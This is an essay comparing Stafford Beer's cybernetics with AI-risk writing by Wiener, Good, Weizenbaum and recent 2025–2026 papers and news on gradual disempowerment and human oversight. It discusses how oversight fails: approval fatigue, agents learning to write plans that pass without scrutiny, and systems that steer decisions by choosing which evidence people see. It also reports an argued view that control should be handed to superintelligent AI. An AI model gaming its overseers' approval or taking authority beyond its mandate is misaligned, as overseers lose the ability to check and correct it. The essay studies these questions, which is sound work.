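Many current worries about AI have a parallel somewhere in Beer's work. Saying that he anticipated them can mean that he made the same claim as a later author, that he raised the same question, perhaps with a different answer, or that he influenced the later author. Showing that two texts make the same claim requires comparing their premises as well as their conclusions. It is easier to show that they share a question, since both writers need only have considered it. Showing influence requires evidence such as a citation or a letter, because two people can reach the same thought independently.

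The LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* notes a strong overlap between the 1960 article by Wiener, who gave cybernetics its name, and the online forum's discussions of AI risk. This is evidence that they share claims, not that anyone on the forum got the ideas from Wiener. The article clearly influenced the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who quoted it in *Science* in 1972 and wrote that what Wiener had described as a possibility was now a reality.

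### Wiener on late correction

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked the common belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it. The article appeared in May 1960, a few weeks before Beer described his cybernetic factory at Allerton Park. Wiener's main evidence was a checkers (draughts) program that gave numerical weights to factors such as the pieces won and lost, and chose the move with the highest total. From time to time it stopped to work out which weights would have corresponded best to the games won so far, then played on with those. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

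The designer of such a machine no longer knows why it makes a particular move. Wiener accepted that people might eventually be able to understand any machine, but perhaps not until long after it had finished its task. Being able to switch the machine off does not solve this problem, because people also need to know when to do so. He compared them to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand because they get no information about the position of their limbs. If a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum productivity, its owner may be bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener wrote that people who can't intervene in time had better be sure that the machine's purpose is the one they really want, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

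Beer's design would handle the overproduction of bottles better. Suppose the factory makes 100,000 a day and sells 60,000. After 180 days it has 7.2 million unsold bottles. A homeostat with unsold stock as its essential variable, and a limit of 400,000, would start changing its settings after ten days, even if the owner had noticed nothing. But a homeostat that held output steady would have kept the overproduction going, so Wiener's warning about purposes applies to the choice of variable, which Beer had left open in 1960.

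Wiener and Beer disagreed more deeply about whether people need to understand the machines they use. Wiener thought it dangerous to lose that understanding because people need it to step in. Beer held that nobody fully understands a firm even without a machine, so he was content to use one that could not explain its decisions. His view is reasonable where a bad setting shows up in the accounts and the firm survives to try another. It is much less reasonable for Wiener's other example, a learning machine that controls nuclear weapons and has trained on war games. If the rules of the game do not match what a country wants, the machine might win on points in a way that destroys the country.

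Some people with practical experience of automatic control also had doubts. *Computer Management Control Systems Through the Looking Glass*, a paper in *Management Science* from the same period, drew on the design and operation of SAGE, the American air-defence computer system. It pointed to compromises in defining the rules of such systems and problems with the idea that an executive control system could be adaptive.

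In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener had extended his argument to organisations. He wrote that a bureau, an army or a corporation that uses people as cogs is also a machine, though its parts are flesh and blood. Whether people entrust their decisions to such a machine or to one of metal, he argued, they will get the right answers only if they ask the right questions. Beer agreed that a firm and a circuit can be systems of the same kind, but Wiener used the likeness to warn about what organisations do to the people inside them. The critics who called Beer's model a tyranny made much the same complaint. Wiener's pairing of flesh and metal also resembles the title of the Newcastle lecture, but two shared words aren't enough to establish that Beer had the passage in mind.

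### Good and Weizenbaum

The British mathematician I. J. Good published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" in 1965, the year *Nature* printed Beer's lecture. Good began by asserting that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

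Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to use vast artificial neural circuits whose behaviour would be only partly explicable. Beer was also willing to use a brain that nobody could fully explain, but for a different reason. Good's case for delegation depends on the machine being cleverer than people, whereas Beer's depends on it having more variety, meaning that it can be in more states. A pond has far more variety than a works manager without being cleverer. Beer's argument therefore applies even to quite stupid machines, and gives no reason to expect an intelligence explosion.

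Wiener had already made an objection that applies to Good's proviso about docility. He observed that slaveholders wanted their slaves to be both intelligent and subservient, but that these qualities are not fully compatible. A clever Greek slave, he argued, must often have dominated his duller Roman master. Beer's researcher of 1965, the manager's "handmaiden" who nevertheless shapes the decision, is in a similar position. But Beer thought the researcher and the manager could work well together if they understood each other.

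Weizenbaum's objection to delegation was moral. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and he was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that computers should not make decisions that call for human wisdom and sympathy, such as those of a judge or a psychiatrist, whether or not they can, because they have not lived a human life. He also thought that many large programs had become too complex for anyone to understand, which allowed the people who used them to deny responsibility for the results.

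Beer could accept the point about disowning results, since he held that a researcher may not design a solution and then walk away. Weizenbaum's prohibition is harder to fit into cybernetics. If a program behaved exactly as a good judge does, then by Ashby's definition of a machine there would be no difference between them to object to. Weizenbaum's view also has a drawback, because defendants would have to forgo the program even if its verdicts were fairer. But it protects people's place in the system, which Beer's designs did not. People apparently kept their place in his later model because no machine existed to replace them, and that reason disappears once somebody builds one.

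### Many small delegations

Wiener, Good and Weizenbaum mostly considered what one machine might do. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues consider what happens when firms, governments and households each delegate a little at a time. They argue that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but largely because these systems need human work. A government that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep them reasonably content. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can be less responsive to them.

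If AI takes over the work, that dependence ends. This can happen without any AI system seeking power. A firm that keeps strict human oversight loses business to firms that don't, and states face similar pressure from their rivals. One institution can't easily rescue the others, either. If the government supports everyone who has lost their wages, citizens come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. They might still vote, while their politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and what the existing law means.

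Each step in delegating control can be sensible on its own. Suppose a steel firm hands its pricing to a machine, then its purchasing, then its hiring, each time after a trial in which the machine did better than the staff. Ten years later nobody at the firm knows how to set a price, and returning pricing to the staff would cost far more than the handover saved. Kulveit and colleagues add that people will stop training for work they expect machines to do, so the skills may disappear even before the machines arrive.

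*Gradual Disempowerment* does not cite Beer, but it describes the same pressure that he did, from a world too fast and complicated for people to manage unaided. Beer wanted firms to respond by delegating more. The argument Kulveit and colleagues make about whole societies also resembles his point about the foremen, because human participation does a job that people may not notice until it stops. But Beer worried that production would become less well coordinated, while they fear that it might be very well coordinated and no longer serve people. Beer's test of a good organisation, that it can survive, would not prevent this, because a firm that bought from machines and sold to machines might be viable.

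Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that such scenarios treat technology as the driving force and leave out organised resistance. They include feedback that makes the problem worse, but none that slows it. People also act on their expectations. A bank can fail merely because its customers believe it will, and fear of AI could similarly change the course of AI before the feared outcome arrives.

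There is some evidence of resistance. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57 per cent of Americans opposed the construction of a data centre in their community. But 77 per cent worried about electricity costs, and someone can oppose a data centre for that reason while using AI that runs in another state. Kulveit and colleagues also considered whether people would notice and resist, and suggested that AI could help governments suppress protest. Jedlička is right that a good model needs the opposing feedback, but it is uncertain whether that feedback would be strong enough, and early enough to meet Wiener's objection.

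*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes remedies that include taxing AI revenue, measuring how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a restriction costs firms, the more they gain by getting around it.

### Approval without control

Compulsory oversight also achieves little if the overseer merely approves what the system proposes. In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, which reviews earlier research, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that this is becoming normal with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps. Agents ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve. People are also more likely to agree with a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view. Over time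 they lose the skills they need to spot mistakes. And if developers train a system on its users' approvals, tired users' approvals count as successes, so the system may learn to write plans that are easy to approve without scrutiny.

If 20 agents each ask for approval 30 times an hour, and a proper check takes 30 seconds, one reviewer can check only 120 of the 600 requests. Even with enough time, a reviewer who can only approve or reject has a variety of two. She can keep everything as it is by rejecting every request, but she can't steer the work towards a result that no agent has proposed. Beer's levels of management had more power, at least in theory, because they could send back an amended plan.

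The system may also settle much of a decision before a person is asked to approve it. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that authority often begins with setting the terms of a decision. If a welfare agency's software measures need by predicted cost, it helps determine who counts as needy before a caseworker opens the file. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) argues that in research teams, an actor that controls which hypotheses, evidence or alternatives the others see can shape a decision without any right to approve it.

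Beer made the same claim about human advisers in 1965, and this is his closest match with the current debate. Both arguments also rest on the same premise, that whoever chooses the evidence and options makes much of the decision. The later writers may have got the idea from economists, who had also distinguished formal from real authority, rather than from Beer.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) presents human review of general-purpose AI in policing as a dilemma. An officer who verifies an analysis properly has to repeat the work the system was supposed to save, so the system saves work only if officers check less thoroughly. This is too strong as a general rule, because some results are much easier to check than to produce. A timetable, for example, may take days to construct and minutes to test for clashes. But the claim is plausible for a summary of police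 intelligence, where the worst error may be an omission that only someone who had read the originals would notice.

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) gives evidence that a machine can also help by limiting people's options. In the study, 1,600 participants played a wildfire-control game. An AI agent narrowed the possible actions, the player chose from those left, and decisions improved. However, a welfare office, unlike a game, has no agreed measure of success. The researchers also used an algorithm to optimise how much choice to leave the players. That is harmless in a game, but in an institution the power to set that level would itself be an important prerogative.

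Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent acts. They also doubt that better explanations will be enough, because users seldom study them closely and an explanation can sway the reader. Their suggestions include having reviewers record their own decision before seeing the agent's, do some of the work unaided, and be tested with planted errors. Recording a decision first should help against undue influence from the agent's answer, but not when the agent has already selected the reviewer's evidence.

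### The dispute of November 2026

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, Axios, 25 November 2026) describes a view held by some employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. They think that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. They argue that once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, it becomes irrational or even unethical to refuse to give it control. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they think should largely replace human drivers once statistics show that they are safer.

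Mills cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, including one that AI should make "life-critical" decisions. Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, objected to any "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. Castro reports that Amodei wanted AI to remain subject to democratic processes and accused Axios of blurring the difference between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control while changing little in what they built. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief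 denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks.

The distinction between governing and completing a task is clear for a car, but less so for Beer's designs. A machine that decides what a steelworks buys and makes also affects who keeps a job there, even though running the works may look like a task. In Chile, sorting production figures and raising alarms became part of how the government managed the economy. Amodei seems to accept that tasks can add up to something more in at least one case. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of its codebase in September and was speeding up work on the next model. Amodei warned that AI which builds its own successors may need limits, and Castro reports that Amodei wanted people to keep supervising it.

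Castro also quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. Beer thought in 1959 that firms and economies were already beyond understanding, but that people could still manage them. If he was right, people can stop understanding a system without losing control of it. They would lose control only if they also lost the ability to notice a bad result and change it, which is what Wiener feared.

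### Beer's model in recent work on AI

Some recent work on AI draws on Beer directly. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026) cite him and apply his Viable System Model to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. They find it more useful to ask which combination of models, tools, institutions and incentives could produce general intelligence at scale than to ask which AI model is smartest. Beer's model suits that question because it describes the functions of a whole organisation. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), a paper on governing groups of AI agents in finance, lists his *Brain of the Firm* among its references.

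*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) models human oversight as a cybernetic loop in which people monitor a system, decide and intervene. It cites the psychologists Carver and Scheier for this idea, so cybernetic language alone does not show Beer's influence.

*The CASE Framework* (2026) applies Ashby's law and the Viable System Model to companies that use AI agents. It dates both to the 1950s, which is right for the law but too early for the model. It argues that showing a safeguard works for one agent doesn't show how 200 of them will affect each other. Two hundred agents form 19,900 pairs, so a supervisor can't watch every interaction and needs a structure that handles most of them at lower levels. Beer designed his model for that purpose, but in 1960 he had wanted the machine to be the brain of the firm, whereas in *The CASE Framework* the machines do the work and the model helps people supervise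 them.
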